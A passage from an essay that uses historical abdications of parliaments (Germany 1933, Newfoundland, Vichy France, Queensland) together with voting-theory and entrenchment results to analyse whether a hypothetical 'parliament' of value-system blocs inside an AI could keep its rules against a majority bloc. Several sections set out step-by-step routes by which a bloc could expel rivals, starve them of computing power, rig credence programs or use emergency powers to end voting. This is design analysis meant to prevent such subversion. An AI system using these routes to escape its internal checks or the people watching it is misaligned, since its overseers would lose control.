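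The government also changed the attendance rule. The Reichstag couldn't amend the constitution if more than a third of its members stayed away. Wilhelm Frick, the interior minister, proposed counting absent members as present if they had no excuse or if the house could exclude them. The Reichstag's president, the Nazi leader Hermann Göring, would decide alone who had an excuse. The Reichstag adopted the rule on 23 March, just before it debated the Enabling Act, and only the Social Democrats spoke against it. Schneider thinks the Reichstag gave up parliamentary democracy with this vote, before it voted on the Enabling Act.

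#### Would a full Reichstag have passed it?

The Enabling Act passed by 444 votes to 94. With 538 members voting, attendance was well above the required 432, and 359 votes would have been enough. Göring wrongly left out the Communist seats and announced a threshold of only 252 votes, but the act also passed on the correct count.

If all 109 absent members had attended and voted no, the result would have been 444 to 203. A two-thirds majority of 647 votes is 432, so the act would still have passed with 12 votes to spare. The Bundestag, Germany's present parliament, also concludes that the Communists' votes could not have stopped it.

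The new attendance rule didn't decide the result either, although the research service credits it with producing the two-thirds majority. Morsey notes that nobody needed to use it, because 94 Social Democrats came and voted no. Even if they had all stayed away, 444 members would have remained, 12 more than the old rule required. The new rule protected against a wider boycott, since under the old one 13 members of the middle parties could have stopped the vote by joining the Social Democrats outside.

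However, keeping members out did take away the Centre Party's power to stop the act by voting no on its own. All 72 Centre deputies in the chamber voted yes. If they had voted no, the act would have had 372 votes. That would have been 60 too few in a full Reichstag, but it was enough in the chamber that met, as long as the smaller parties still voted yes.

These calculations assume that the 444 would have voted the same way in a full and free Reichstag. The act would have failed in such a Reichstag if 13 of them had voted no. We can't know whether that many would have, so we can conclude only that the missing votes were too few to change the result, not that the act had two-thirds support.

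The upper house, which represented the German states, let the act through that same evening without objection. By then the Nazis or commissioners appointed from Berlin controlled every state government that sent delegates to the house.

#### A loan that nobody could recall

By its terms, the Enabling Act would expire on 1 April 1937, or earlier if a different government took office, and it protected the existence of both houses and the rights of the president. But an assembly's right to take back its power offers little protection if the government holding that power can change the assembly, as Hitler's did. Within four months, his government had annulled the Communist and Social Democratic seats and banned every party except its own. It abolished the upper house in February 1934 and merged the presidency with Hitler's own office that August.

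The Reichstag, by then entirely Nazi, renewed the Enabling Act in 1937 and 1939. In 1943 Hitler extended it by his own decree. The Allies repealed it after Germany's defeat, and the West German constitution of 1949 included an eternity clause to prevent anything similar.

Schneider also cites Arnold Brecht, a former senior official, who thought that judges and civil servants would probably have defended the republic against an open coup. Once Hitler had become chancellor legally and the Reichstag had passed the act, they saw no choice but to carry out his laws. An AI designed to carry out any motion passed by the correct procedure would have no reason to refuse either.

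### Newfoundland, 1933

Newfoundland was then a self-governing dominion of the British Empire, like Canada. Debt ended its self-government. By 1933, interest payments were taking more than half of the government's revenue.

During the 1932 election, Frederick Alderdice promised to look into replacing the elected government with an appointed commission for a time, and to consult the voters before doing so. His party won 24 of the 27 seats in the lower house. A British royal commission then recommended suspending self-government in return for help with the debt. Alderdice didn't hold the promised vote, and in November 1933 both houses of the legislature asked the king to carry out the suspension. The request needed only simple majorities, and the opposition was too small to block it.

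The British Parliament passed the necessary act in December. The following February, a governor and six appointed commissioners took over, and Newfoundlanders no longer had a legislature. Under the bargain, they would get self-government back once the island could support itself and its people asked for it.

Military spending during the Second World War repaired the island's finances, but Newfoundland had no legislature to insist that Britain keep its promise. The British government had Newfoundlanders elect a convention to recommend options for a referendum, and the convention voted 29 to 16 against including union with Canada. Britain put union on the ballot anyway, and in July 1948 it won with about 52% of the vote. Newfoundlanders have elected a provincial legislature since 1949, but Newfoundland never became a self-governing dominion again.

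This happened without anyone breaking the agreement, which specified when self-government should return but left the British government to decide how. An AI's parliament would face a similar risk if it handed its power to a program until some condition was met, because the program itself might determine whether the condition had been met.

### France, 1940

In June 1940 Germany defeated France and occupied the north, including Paris. The French parliament met in the casino at Vichy, in the unoccupied south. To change the constitution, each chamber first had to agree that it needed revising. The two chambers then sat together as the National Assembly, which could amend the constitution by an absolute majority.

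On 9 July the Chamber of Deputies voted 395 to 3, and the Senate 229 to 1, to revise the constitution. The next day the National Assembly voted 569 to 80, with about 20 abstentions, to give all powers to the government under Marshal Philippe Pétain so that he could issue a new constitution.

Many members were missing. The Chamber had expelled most of its Communists in January, 27 members had sailed for Morocco on the liner *Massilia*, and others couldn't reach Vichy. As in Germany, the absentees couldn't have changed the result, because the 569 votes in favor were a majority of the roughly 930 seats the two chambers had at full strength.

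The Assembly voted on the understanding that the nation would ratify the new constitution, but Pétain never presented one. On 11 July he declared himself head of state and adjourned both chambers until further notice. In August 1944 Charles de Gaulle's provisional government declared Pétain's constitutional acts void. Elections returned only after the Allied armies and the Free French drove out the Germans.

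### Why members agreed

In Queensland, the new councillors voted away their power because they had come to do so. The German and French votes are harder to explain. In *Ruling Oneself Out* (2008), the sociologist Ermakoff compared the two and found the usual explanations incomplete or misleading. Ermakoff's later Politika article, *Abdication and political collapse*, tests three of these explanations on the German Centre Party.

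Threats alone can't explain the yes votes. The deputies were under threat, but all 94 Social Democrats voted no, though they were in more danger than the Centre. Ermakoff rejects the explanation that they had nothing left to lose, because some of them had considered abstaining in the hope of reaching an understanding with the Nazis. In Vichy, too, 80 members voted no in the same frightening conditions as the rest. Threats may still have been necessary to get the Centre to vote yes.

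Another explanation is that the deputies miscalculated. Oskar Farny, a Centre deputy who voted yes, wrote after the war that in 1933 nobody could have known what Hitler would do. Hitler had made reassuring promises. Heinrich Brüning, a former chancellor from the Centre, later recalled that a promised letter about restoring civil liberties never came, though Schneider thinks Brüning misremembered the timing.

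But the Centre's leaders had described the danger themselves. Its chairman, Ludwig Kaas, warned in early March that the Nazis wanted a monopoly of power. A confidential party memo discussed what had happened to the Catholic party in Fascist Italy, and rumours that the Centre would be next. Ermakoff therefore thinks many deputies chose first and then found beliefs to justify the choice. The evidence is strong that they knew what Hitler wanted. They could more plausibly have misjudged whether his promises, the president or the army would hold him back.

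Ermakoff rejects the remaining explanation, that the Centre secretly agreed with Hitler, because the records show too much anguish. On the morning of the vote, Brüning told his colleagues that the bill was the most monstrous demand anyone had ever made of a parliament. Another deputy, Friedrich Dessauer, wrote soon afterwards that the decision was one of the hardest of his life.

Ermakoff's explanation is that few deputies wanted to stand out, so most waited for signs of what the group would do. Kaas told the deputies that nobody could take responsibility for an isolated vote and that they all had to vote the same way. Christine Teusch, Helene Weber and Joseph Wirth still opposed the act at a meeting that afternoon, but every Centre deputy present in the chamber voted for it.

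Waiting can produce agreement because members may copy those who have already committed themselves or guess what the rest will do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled the copying in 1978 by giving each person a threshold, which is the number of others who must act first. In his model, two nearly identical groups can reach opposite results. If ten undecided members have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the first votes yes without waiting for anyone, the second follows, and eventually all ten vote yes. If the second member's threshold is 2 instead of 1, only the first votes yes.

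This explains why members voted together, but not why they voted yes. Threats and promises may have persuaded a few members to choose yes first, with the others following. If so, coercion mattered more than its direct effect on each member would suggest. Ermakoff also relies heavily on testimony, much of it from people who later had reason to say that everyone had acted together.

Some members were less likely to follow the others. In *Political Dynasties in Defense of Democracy*, Lacroix, Méon and Oosterlinck found that support for democracy in the French vote was stronger among members whose political families had been founded by defenders of democratic ideals. A VoxEU column on the same research concludes that democracy is more resilient when members of parliament do not follow the herd.

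AI delegates might not fear prison or want others to share the blame, but they could still act on guesses about what the others will do. Suppose again that dissolution needs two-thirds of the votes. Either B or C could supply the 12 votes A lacks, and A offers a small share of the AI's resources to whichever agrees first. If C expects B to accept, C has a reason to accept first, because refusing would forfeit the share without saving the parliament. B can reason the same way. Both might refuse if each were sure the other would. A secret ballot would stop delegates from copying earlier votes, but it wouldn't stop them from accepting an offer because they expect someone else to take it.

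### Thresholds and the way back

| Case | Formal threshold | Changes made first | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 1660–65 | No set procedure; all three estates swore the oath | None to the estates' membership, but the king shut the city gates | A king gave up absolute rule in 1848 |
| Queensland, 1922 | Met, after two refusals | Government added members pledged to abolition | The upper house never returned; elections to the lower house continued |
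| Germany, 1933 | Met, even if every absentee had voted no | Government kept opponents out and changed the attendance rule | Free elections, after the Allied victory |
| Newfoundland, 1933 | Met by simple majority | None, but the promised public vote never took place | A provincial legislature, after referendums arranged by Britain |
| France, 1940 | Met, even if every absentee had voted no | Chamber had expelled Communists months earlier | Free elections, after the liberation |

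Only Queensland's government clearly had to change the membership to win. Germany's two-thirds rule partly worked as intended, since it forced Hitler to seek votes outside his coalition. It failed because members who could have refused gave him those votes.

A rule that stopped every assembly from giving up its power could also protect a dictatorship. In November 1976 the Cortes, the assembly of Francisco Franco's dictatorship in Spain, approved the law that opened the way to parliamentary democracy. Ermakoff counts this as an abdication too, so the rule would have blocked it.

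Germany, France and Newfoundland regained elections only because outsiders acted. *Abdication, Collective Alignment, and the Problem of Directionality* (2016), a review of Ermakoff's book, describes votes like theirs as closing off any pathway back to constitutional rule. Denmark did return to it from within, but only after a new king inherited absolute power and decided to give it up.

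## How much do supermajorities and delays help if the rules can be voted on too?

If ending the parliament takes two-thirds of the delegates, bloc A, with 55 of the 100 votes, is 12 short. But if a simple majority can still expel delegates, A could expel B's 30 and hold 55 of the remaining 70 seats, or 79%. Hitler's government similarly kept deputies out of the Reichstag in 1933. At the next vote, A could end the parliament without breaking any rule.

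A needs to expel only 18 of B's 45 delegates. That leaves 82 delegates, and A's 55 votes are just enough for two-thirds. A higher threshold only means more expulsions. A would have to expel 27 delegates if ending the parliament took three-quarters of the votes, 39 if it took nine-tenths, and all 45 if it had to be unanimous.

A could also lower the threshold. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barberà and Jackson, 2004) describes how voters did this in California. School bonds used to need two-thirds of the vote, but a simple majority could change that requirement. In 2000, Proposition 39 cut it to 55%. The proposition passed with 53.4%, which wouldn't have been enough to pass a school bond even under the new rule.

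Requiring a two-thirds majority for every rule-changing motion, including motions about membership and thresholds, would stop A from expelling anyone on its own. But a bloc that reaches 67 seats even once could still end voting. If there is a 1% chance in each session that some bloc does both, the parliament has the same 37% chance of surviving 100 sessions as before. If seats reflect credences, the AI also thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the value system of a bloc with 67 seats is wrong.

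B and C must also vote together to block a two-thirds motion, since blocking takes 34 votes, while B has 30 and C has 15.

### Waiting for a second vote

The parliament could instead require two votes on any abolition motion, ten sessions apart. As before, suppose the majority has a 10% chance of changing hands after each session. The chance that A holds the majority at the second vote is

(1 + 0.8^10) / 2 ≈ 0.55,

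where 0.8 is 1 minus twice the chance of a change. In about 35% of cases A never loses its majority, and in another 20% it loses the majority and wins it back.

A longer wait hardly helps, because this chance never falls below one half. Requiring a yes vote in every session of the wait is stricter, since A then succeeds only if it never loses its majority, which happens in 35% of cases. If the motion had to pass again in each of the next 44 sessions, A's chance would fall below 1%.

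These figures assume that B and C would vote no if they were ahead. If they would rather end voting themselves, they can start their own motion when A's fails. Each period of ten sessions then has at least a 55% chance of ending the parliament, whichever side is ahead at the start, so the chance that voting survives 100 sessions is at most about one in 3,000. A delay therefore protects a parliament from an unusual majority, but not from a series of majorities that all want to abolish voting.

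A could also use the waiting period to protect its majority, for example by choosing which evidence the AI collects about the rival value systems. If this cut the chance of a change from 10% to 1% per session, A would have a 91% chance of winning the second vote. If A could call extra sessions, it might get through all ten in an afternoon, so the wait would have to last long enough for the AI to learn something, however many sessions that takes.

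### Giving every bloc a veto

If every bloc must agree to any rule change, A can't change the rules without B and C, however many seats it wins. But each bloc can then veto good changes too.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines this trade-off for an agreement between states about AI chips. Each chip would contain a processor that enforces shared rules about what the chip may compute. A few major states or groups of states would all have to sign any change to those rules, which makes it hard for one of them to use the rules for its own political ends. However, new restrictions could then be no stricter than the party most willing to take risks would accept, and the more parties there are, the more risk that party is likely to accept.

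Reforms also become much harder to pass as the number of blocs grows. If each bloc independently accepts a useful reform 90% of the time, three blocs will all accept it 73% of the time, but twenty blocs only 12%.

A party with a veto can also use it to force concessions from the others. In the chip agreement, each version of the rules would expire after a few months, and chips without a valid version would lock down, so a state could refuse to sign the next version until it got what it wanted. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority extend the old version, or letting chips fall back on a basic set of permitted uses.

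By analogy, how much blocs in an internal parliament would concede to remove another bloc's veto depends on what happens when they disagree. If vetoing an abolition motion only means that the parliament keeps meeting, the other blocs have little reason to concede much. They would concede far more to remove a veto over a budget that the AI needs in order to act.

Some reforms would still be harder to pass. Suppose someone thinks of a new moral theory and the AI gives it 10% credence. The theory's delegates would take seats from the existing blocs, any one of which could block their admission.

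Aarne and Petrie think major states would probably insist on a veto anyway, because under a supermajority rule the others could combine against one of them. For instance, the others might slow down the type of chip that state mainly uses. B faces the same danger under a two-thirds rule, since A and C together have 70 votes.

| Protection | What it assumes about membership | What it assumes about turnover | Main cost |
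|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds to end voting | A simple majority can't add or remove delegates | No bloc ever reaches two-thirds | Some reforms with majority support fail |
| Second vote ten sessions later | A majority can't change the seats during the wait | Majorities change often, and the next one wants to keep voting | Urgent reforms have to wait |
| A veto for every bloc | No vote can remove a bloc or its veto | Nothing | One bloc can block a reform or demand payment for it |

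### Which voting rules would delegates keep?

All three protections fail if a simple majority can repeal them. Economists have studied which voting rules would last if voters could use the current rule to replace it. A rule is self-maintaining if no proposed replacement can win a vote under the current rule.

In Barberà and Jackson's model, a rule is the number of yes votes a motion needs to pass. Voters don't know what the next motion will be, but each has some chance of favouring change. A voter scores 1 if the result matches their wishes and 0 if it doesn't, so they prefer the rule with the higher expected score.

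If all voters are equally likely to favour change and their number is odd, simple majority is the only self-maintaining rule, even if each voter has only a 1% chance of favouring change. Whenever they split, any given voter is more likely to be on the larger side, so they all prefer a rule that lets the larger side win.

The result can fail when voters differ. Suppose six out of ten voters favour change 99% of the time and the other four only 1% of the time. The threshold starts at a simple majority of six votes. The six reformers would prefer a threshold of four, and they have just enough votes to adopt it. But four votes are now enough to change the rule again, so the four conservatives raise the threshold to eight, which they prefer. The reformers can't undo this, and passing a motion is now harder than it was at the start. Barberà and Jackson also give an example with five voters in which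 no rule lasts. Three of them would lower the threshold from three to two, and the other two would then raise it back.

Koray (2000), in *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems*, had already reached a harsher conclusion about choices among several options. Voters can rank voting rules by the option each rule would pick. Koray calls a rule self-selective if a society using it to choose among voting rules ends up with the same rule.

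Majority voting fails this test when preferences form a cycle, as with the three equal blocs described earlier, where *x* beats *y*, *y* beats *z* and *z* beats *x*. If the present rule picks *x*, two-thirds of the delegates would prefer a rule that picks *z*, so that rule would win a majority vote against the present one. The same happens if the present rule picks *y* or *z*.

Koray proved that, among rules that follow unanimous preferences and treat all options alike, only a dictatorship passes the test in every case. Because the rival rules might pick any selection of the options, a self-selective rule must give the same result whichever losing options are available. Arrow's theorem, a famous result in voting theory, shows that only a dictatorship can rank three or more options with this kind of independence while respecting unanimous preferences. In *Self-selective social choice functions*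 (Koray and Slinko 2008), a constitution first rules out inefficient options. This allows one more kind of rule, which is hardly better because it works against the wishes of one particular voter.

Koray's theorem covers only rules that treat all options alike, so it doesn't apply to a two-thirds rule, which favours the status quo. Barberà and Jackson allow supermajority rules, but they assume that every vote counts equally, so nobody in their model can propose to take away someone else's vote.

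### From majority rule to dictatorship

*Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2026) drops both restrictions. It is mainly about decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). In a DAO, members usually vote with tradable tokens and software carries out the results, much as an AI would if it carried out whatever its parliament decided.

In Gafni's model, a voting rule *f* turns a list of yes and no votes into a decision to pass or reject a motion. All voters share a belief about how likely each pattern of votes is in future decisions. A voter's utility from *f* is the probability that the decision will match their own vote. When someone proposes a replacement *f′*, each voter compares their utility under the two rules and votes accordingly, and *f* decides whether the proposal passes. The rule *f* is self-maintaining if every such proposal fails.

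Whether a voting rule lasts depends on the voters' shared belief about future motions. Any weighted voting rule that requires more than half of the weight lasts under at least one belief. For example, voters who expect only one important decision will keep the present rule if those it favours in that decision have enough votes to block a change. Lasting under every possible belief is much harder. Gafni considers a case between these extremes, in which each voter is equally likely to support or oppose any future motion, independently of the others.

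The answer also depends on whether voters who are indifferent between two rules always keep the present one or might vote either way. Gafni thinks the first assumption is natural in the short term and the second over a long period, when any way of breaking a tie may eventually occur.

The main theorem assumes that voters are independent and that ties can go either way. It covers all rules under which extra support never defeats a motion and unanimous votes always succeed. Only a dictatorship is self-maintaining among these rules.

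An example with three voters shows why. Under majority rule, a voter loses only when both of the others disagree, so each has a 3/4 chance of agreeing with the outcome. Now someone proposes that voter 1 or voter 2 should be able to pass any motion alone. Any motion voter 1 supported would pass, and a motion voter 1 opposed would fail only if voter 2 also opposed it, which happens half the time. Voter 1 would therefore still have a 3/4 chance of agreeing with the outcome, and so would voter 2. Voter 3 would have no influence, and their chance would fall to 1/2.

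| Rule | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Voter 1 or voter 2 can pass a motion alone | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Voter 1 decides everything | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Since voters 1 and 2 are indifferent, they might both vote yes, and two votes are enough. If they do, voter 1 can then pass a motion alone and uses this power to become dictator. The others can't stop this, and voter 1 has no reason to give up a perfect score.

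The proof for larger numbers starts the same way, with a group whose yes votes are just enough to pass a motion and two members of that group. The proposed rule adds two winning combinations of voters, each including one of these members but not the other. Each of the two gains in one case and loses in another that is equally likely. Everyone else in the group gains in both, so the whole group may vote for the change. This shows that every rule except dictatorship can be voted out, but not that every series of changes must end in dictatorship.

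With three voters, the path to dictatorship depends on how indifferent voters vote. If they always keep the present rule, the first proposal fails and majority rule survives under every shared belief. But this protection is weak, because any small benefit to voters 1 and 2 would end their indifference. Looking ahead may not help either. If voters 1 and 2 each have an even chance of being the first to seize power, each expects the average of 1 and 1/2, which is again 3/4.

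With five voters, majority rule fails even without a tie. Each voter agrees with the outcome 11/16 of the time, or about 69%. If three of them took the vote away from the other two, each of the three would agree with the outcome 75% of the time. All three would gain from the change, and they have enough votes to pass it.

#### What this means for blocs

The delegates in each bloc vote together, so Gafni's voters correspond better to blocs than to individual delegates. Under simple majority, bloc A with 55 seats is already a dictator, at least until its seat count changes. If the blocs had 40, 35 and 25 seats instead, any two could pass a motion, as in the three-voter example.

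A two-thirds rule for everything gives a more hopeful result. A motion would need A and either B or C to pass. Gafni calls this a quasi-dictatorship and proves that it is self-maintaining under every shared belief if ties favour the present rule. A and its partner already get their way whenever they agree, so no change can benefit both.

With independent blocs, A agrees with the outcome 7/8 of the time under this rule, and B and C 5/8 of the time. If A became dictator, it would gain 1/8 while B and C each lost 1/8. A could at best compensate one of them in exchange for its vote, which would use up A's whole gain. But this assumes that every motion matters equally to everyone. If more is at stake for A than for C, A can compensate C and still gain. The result also assumes that seats don't change. If they do, A may be able to abolish voting as soon as it holds two-thirds of them.

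#### Does good judgement keep the circle wide?

In the models so far, voters learn nothing from each other. Gafni adds this in another model, where an inner circle of any size makes all the decisions by majority. Everyone benefits from correct decisions, and the circle's members also divide existing resources among themselves. No circle of more than two members is self-maintaining if only the resources matter, but practically everyone keeps the vote if only correct decisions matter, because more voters make fewer mistakes.

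Between the two, the result can depend on where the group starts. If each voter is right 60% of the time and the resources make up 60% of the payoff, a circle of 217 can last, but so can a dictatorship or a very small circle. If the resources make up 90% of the payoff, only the dictatorship and the very small circle can last.

A large ruling circle is also harder to keep when voters are more accurate, because each extra voter corrects fewer mistakes. Gafni suggests that AI could shrink the group that holds power by improving its members' decisions. The same could happen in an AI's parliament if the delegates are very capable. As in the earlier model of bloc A, the case for voting is weaker when the rulers can learn well enough alone.

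There is some evidence that real DAOs are centralised. Gafni cites a study of four major DAOs in which the three or four largest token holders could decide almost every vote if they agreed. In another study, the balance of voting power shifted shortly before more than 14% of decisions, which resembles adding delegates before a vote. But people can also buy tokens, which Gafni's model leaves out, so these findings don't show that the model's mechanism is the cause.

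### Fear of the next change

Voters in the basic model consider only the next rule. More far-sighted voters might reject a change they liked if it would lead to another they didn't. *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2012) studies decisions that affect who will have power later. It finds that an arrangement can last because the alternatives that powerful groups would prefer are themselves unstable.

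Suppose all rule changes need a two-thirds majority and A asks C to help it expel B. Together they have 70 votes, which is enough, and C might welcome a larger share of the AI's resources. But once B is gone, A would hold 79% of the seats and could expel C too. If C foresees this and can't rely on A's promises, it will refuse, so B keeps its seats. C also has less reason to accept A's earlier offer of resources in return for agreeing to dissolve the parliament, because unless A handed them over in advance, nobody could make it do so after the parliament was dissolved.

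Acemoglu and colleagues also find that groups may resist a more efficient arrangement for fear of the further changes it would bring. For instance, B might oppose admitting delegates for a promising new theory if it expected them to help A reach two-thirds later.

Gafni used a computer to test foresight under every weighted voting rule for three, four and five voters. The voters were again independent, but ties favoured the present rule.

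| Voters | Possible rules | Self-maintaining with short-sighted voters | Added by foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| 5 | 1,683 | 80 | 86 |

Some of the rules that last only when voters look ahead are fairer than those that last with short-sighted voters. Under one such rule for five voters, a motion passes if voter 5 and any two others support it, or if the other four all do. Voter 5 agrees with the outcome about 81% of the time, and each of the others does 62.5% of the time. Under every rule that lasts with short-sighted voters, at least one voter agrees with the outcome less than 62.5% of the time. Gafni hasn't shown whether foresight allows more rules to last for every number of voters above five, and a parliament inside an AI might have many more than five blocs.

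Foresight doesn't protect simple majority rule among five voters, however. The three who would exclude the others can move directly to a self-maintaining rule, so they have no later change to fear. Similarly, if bloc A can end voting by itself, it doesn't have to fear being expelled next, as C might.

### A stricter rule for changing the rules

A parliament can also use one rule for ordinary business and another for changing that rule. Barberà and Jackson prove that, in their model, simple majority for ordinary business is always self-maintaining if changing it requires unanimity. Gafni extends this to weighted votes and to every shared belief, as long as ties favour the current rule and the votes cannot split evenly.

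The proof works because majority rule gives as many voters as possible the outcome they want in every decision. With three independent voters, each has a 3/4 chance of agreeing with the outcome, for a total of 9/4. If voter 1 or voter 2 could pass a motion alone, the total would be only 2. No replacement rule can raise the total, so at least one voter won't gain from the change and can block it. In this example, voter 3 can block it, since their chance would fall from 3/4 to 1/2.

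Requiring a two-thirds vote, rather than unanimity, to change the voting rules may not be enough to protect them. Barberà and Jackson give the example of 16 voters, 11 of whom favour change 99% of the time and five only 1% of the time. A simple majority is nine votes, but the 11 would prefer motions to pass with only six. They make up more than two-thirds of the voters, so they can lower the threshold to six.

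Making the rule for ordinary business stricter as well doesn't help. Suppose ordinary motions need three-quarters of the votes, and three groups of roughly equal size expect each motion to please two of them and displease the third. Every motion fails, so each group gets its way only a third of the time. If two groups were enough to pass a motion, each would get its way two-thirds of the time. All three groups therefore want to drop the three-quarters rule, and they would do so even if changing it required unanimity. Requiring unanimity for everything has the same weakness. Three independent voters each agree with the outcome 5/8 of the time under unanimity and 3/4 of the time under majority rule, so they would vote unanimously to switch to majority rule.

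The high threshold should therefore apply only to motions that change the rules, although it still has the drawbacks of a veto. If unanimity requires all 100 delegates to agree, a single delegate can block the admission of a new value system. The proofs cover only replacements for the ordinary voting rule, so they don't show that delegates would keep the unanimity requirement if they could vote on that too.

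Gafni also warns that unless a higher rule's designers are careful, the ordinary rule will cover budgets, appointments and emergencies, and a majority can use those powers to get around the higher rule. By analogy, suppose A has 55 votes, and removing B's delegates requires unanimity, but budgets, appointments and emergencies need only 51 votes. A could give B's delegates too little computing power to read a motion before the vote. It could appoint a new program to calculate the AI's credences, and that program might give B two seats instead of 30. Or it could declare an emergency, let a program of its own act between sessions, and keep postponing the next session.

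## Can a rule forbid its own repeal?

A stricter rule for changing the rules helps only if delegates can't first vote the stricter rule away. Suppose the AI's parliament has two clauses about its own future:

1. The parliament meets and votes in every session.
2. Changing clause 1 takes two-thirds of the delegates.

Bloc A has 55 of the 100 votes, too few to repeal clause 1 while clause 2 is in force. But clause 2 protects only clause 1, so a simple majority can repeal clause 2. Bloc A does that first and then repeals clause 1 with the same 55 votes.

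Australian legislatures have used this two-step attack at least twice, according to the judgments in the High Court of Australia's *Attorney-General for the State of New South Wales v Trethowan* (1931). The 1855 constitution of New South Wales required special majorities for some changes to the upper house, the Legislative Council. The British government noted in a despatch that the new legislature could repeal this requirement by simple majorities, and the legislature did so in 1857. Queensland's constitution required a two-thirds vote to alter its own upper house, but the requirement didn't cover itself, so parliament repealed it in 1908. When Labor later packed that house, it needed only a simple majority there.

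Adding a third clause to protect clause 2 would only add a step to the attack, since A could repeal clause 3, then clause 2, then clause 1. No matter how many clauses are added, the last one is unprotected. Double entrenchment solves this by making clause 2 cover itself: "Changing clause 1 or this clause takes two-thirds of the delegates." A is then 12 votes short of repealing clause 2, just as it is for clause 1.

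### Types of entrenchment clause

In *Omnipotence and Immutability*, the philosopher Peter Suber classifies these clauses by what they cover and how strongly they protect it. A clause may protect only another rule, or itself as well. It may make change harder or, like an eternity clause, rule it out.

| | Protects only another rule | Also protects itself |
|---|---|---|
| Makes change harder | Queensland's two-thirds rule: a simple majority could repeal it first | The two-thirds rule with double entrenchment: two-thirds must agree at every step |
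| Rules change out | "Nobody may ever change clause 1": a simple majority can repeal the ban first | "Nobody may ever change clause 1 or this clause": the rules provide no way to repeal it |

An eternity clause that leaves itself out is therefore weaker than a two-thirds rule that includes itself. Making change hard can also amount to forbidding it in practice. Suber imagines a nation where repealing either a clause permitting slavery or one protecting religious freedom requires 80% of voters. Voters could still repeal the slavery clause, but the religious freedom clause would be almost permanent because so many people support it. In the AI's parliament, a 90% requirement works like an eternity clause as long as bloc C holds 15 seats and votes no.

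It isn't always clear whether a clause protects itself from repeal. The United States Constitution forbids depriving a state of its equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent, but no clause expressly protects the ban itself. Suber thinks the wording doesn't settle whether the other states could repeal the ban first, by an ordinary amendment, because a court might decide that the ban protects itself by implication.

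New Mexico's constitution raised the same question, as Suber describes in *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself*. One section set out how to amend the constitution, and a second allowed changes to the first only through a constitutional convention. In 1970 the state's attorney general concluded that voters could repeal the second section without a convention, because it didn't protect itself. Voters rejected the repeal in 1965, 1970 and 1971.

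New Mexico also found a way to alter a protected rule without changing its text. The protected section let legislators propose amendments at any regular session. In 1964, without a convention, the state amended a different part of the constitution to introduce annual sessions, but limited sessions in even-numbered years to a short list of subjects that did not include constitutional amendments. One attorney general decided this had changed the protected section by implication. His successor disagreed, arguing that "regular session" had always meant a session in an odd-numbered year. Double entrenchment would not have prevented this, because nobody tried to repeal either section.

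### The test in New South Wales

In 1929 the parliament of New South Wales closed the gap that an earlier parliament had used in 1857. It added section 7A to the state constitution, requiring any bill to abolish the Legislative Council to be approved by a majority of voters in a referendum held at least two months after both houses had passed it. A bill to repeal section 7A had to meet the same requirements.

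A new government wanted to repeal section 7A and abolish the Council. In December 1930 the two houses finished passing a bill for each purpose, without a referendum on either. The Council had introduced both bills itself. Justice Rich of the High Court thought the Council had relied on the belief that neither could lawfully receive royal assent without a referendum. Two councillors then sued to stop anyone presenting the bills to the governor for assent, and the state's Supreme Court granted an injunction.

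The government argued that the parliament of 1929 couldn't bind the parliament of 1930. The High Court rejected this argument by three votes to two. The government appealed to the Privy Council in London and lost again in *Attorney-General for New South Wales v Trethowan* (1932).

Both courts relied on the Colonial Laws Validity Act, which the British Parliament passed in 1865. It gave colonial legislatures full power to make laws about their own constitution, powers and procedure, provided they passed those laws in the "manner and form" that existing law required. This condition applied to the bill to repeal section 7A because the bill concerned the legislature's powers. Section 7A was still in force and required a referendum, which the judges counted as part of the manner of passing a law, so the legislature had to hold one.

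Chief Justice Gavan Duffy dissented because he thought the Act had given the parliament of 1930 the same powers it gave the parliament of 1929, so the body that imposed the condition could also remove it. The other dissenter, Justice McTiernan, thought section 7A took power away from parliament instead of regulating how parliament used it. He compared it to a law that let people change their wills only if a majority of their next of kin approved.

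The majority's reasoning doesn't extend to eternity clauses. The lawyers defending section 7A conceded that parliament could repeal an Act with a clause forbidding its repeal. Justice Dixon wrote that a colonial legislature could fix how later laws must pass, but could not make its constitution any more rigid than that.

The reasoning also depends on the Act of 1865. New South Wales had to follow its own rule because a higher parliament had passed a law requiring it to, and because judges outside the legislature were willing to enforce that law. By analogy, an AI's parliament would need a rule that its delegates didn't make, and someone other than the delegates to apply it.

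Suber describes a similar case in South Africa, whose 1909 constitution also came from the British Parliament. It protected certain rights against racial discrimination, and changing either these protections or the amendment rule itself took two-thirds of both houses sitting together. The government tried to get around this rule with simple majorities, but the country's highest court stopped it in 1952. The government then packed parliament until it had two-thirds. Double entrenchment had prevented the two-step attack but not the older method of adding members.

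### Parliaments with nothing above them

The Australian judges didn't have to decide whether a sovereign parliament can bind its successors, because the legislature in their case wasn't sovereign. The British constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey had argued that it can't. A sovereign parliament can make or repeal any law, so if an earlier parliament had passed a law that today's parliament couldn't repeal, today's parliament wouldn't be sovereign. A law that claims to be permanent is therefore as easy to repeal as any other.

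A law that forbids its own repeal might still be useful as a warning. McTiernan quoted the jurist James Bryce, who thought that declaring a statute unchangeable would add a stage to its repeal and alert the public that parliament was reversing a solemn decision. Bryce called this restraint moral rather than legal. An AI's parliament might get the same benefit if people who could switch the AI off were watching.

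Dicey thought Parliament could give up its sovereignty completely, for instance by transferring it to another body. For an internal parliament, this view gives the worst combination, because the delegates could end voting but couldn't make a binding promise to continue it.

Suber's *Self-Application* explains that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished two kinds of unlimited lawmaking power. A parliament with self-embracing omnipotence can pass any law, including one that permanently reduces its own power. A parliament with continuing omnipotence can pass any law except one that permanently reduces the power of later parliaments. Hart thought it was a question of fact which kind a country's parliament has. British courts have generally treated their parliament as having the continuing kind.

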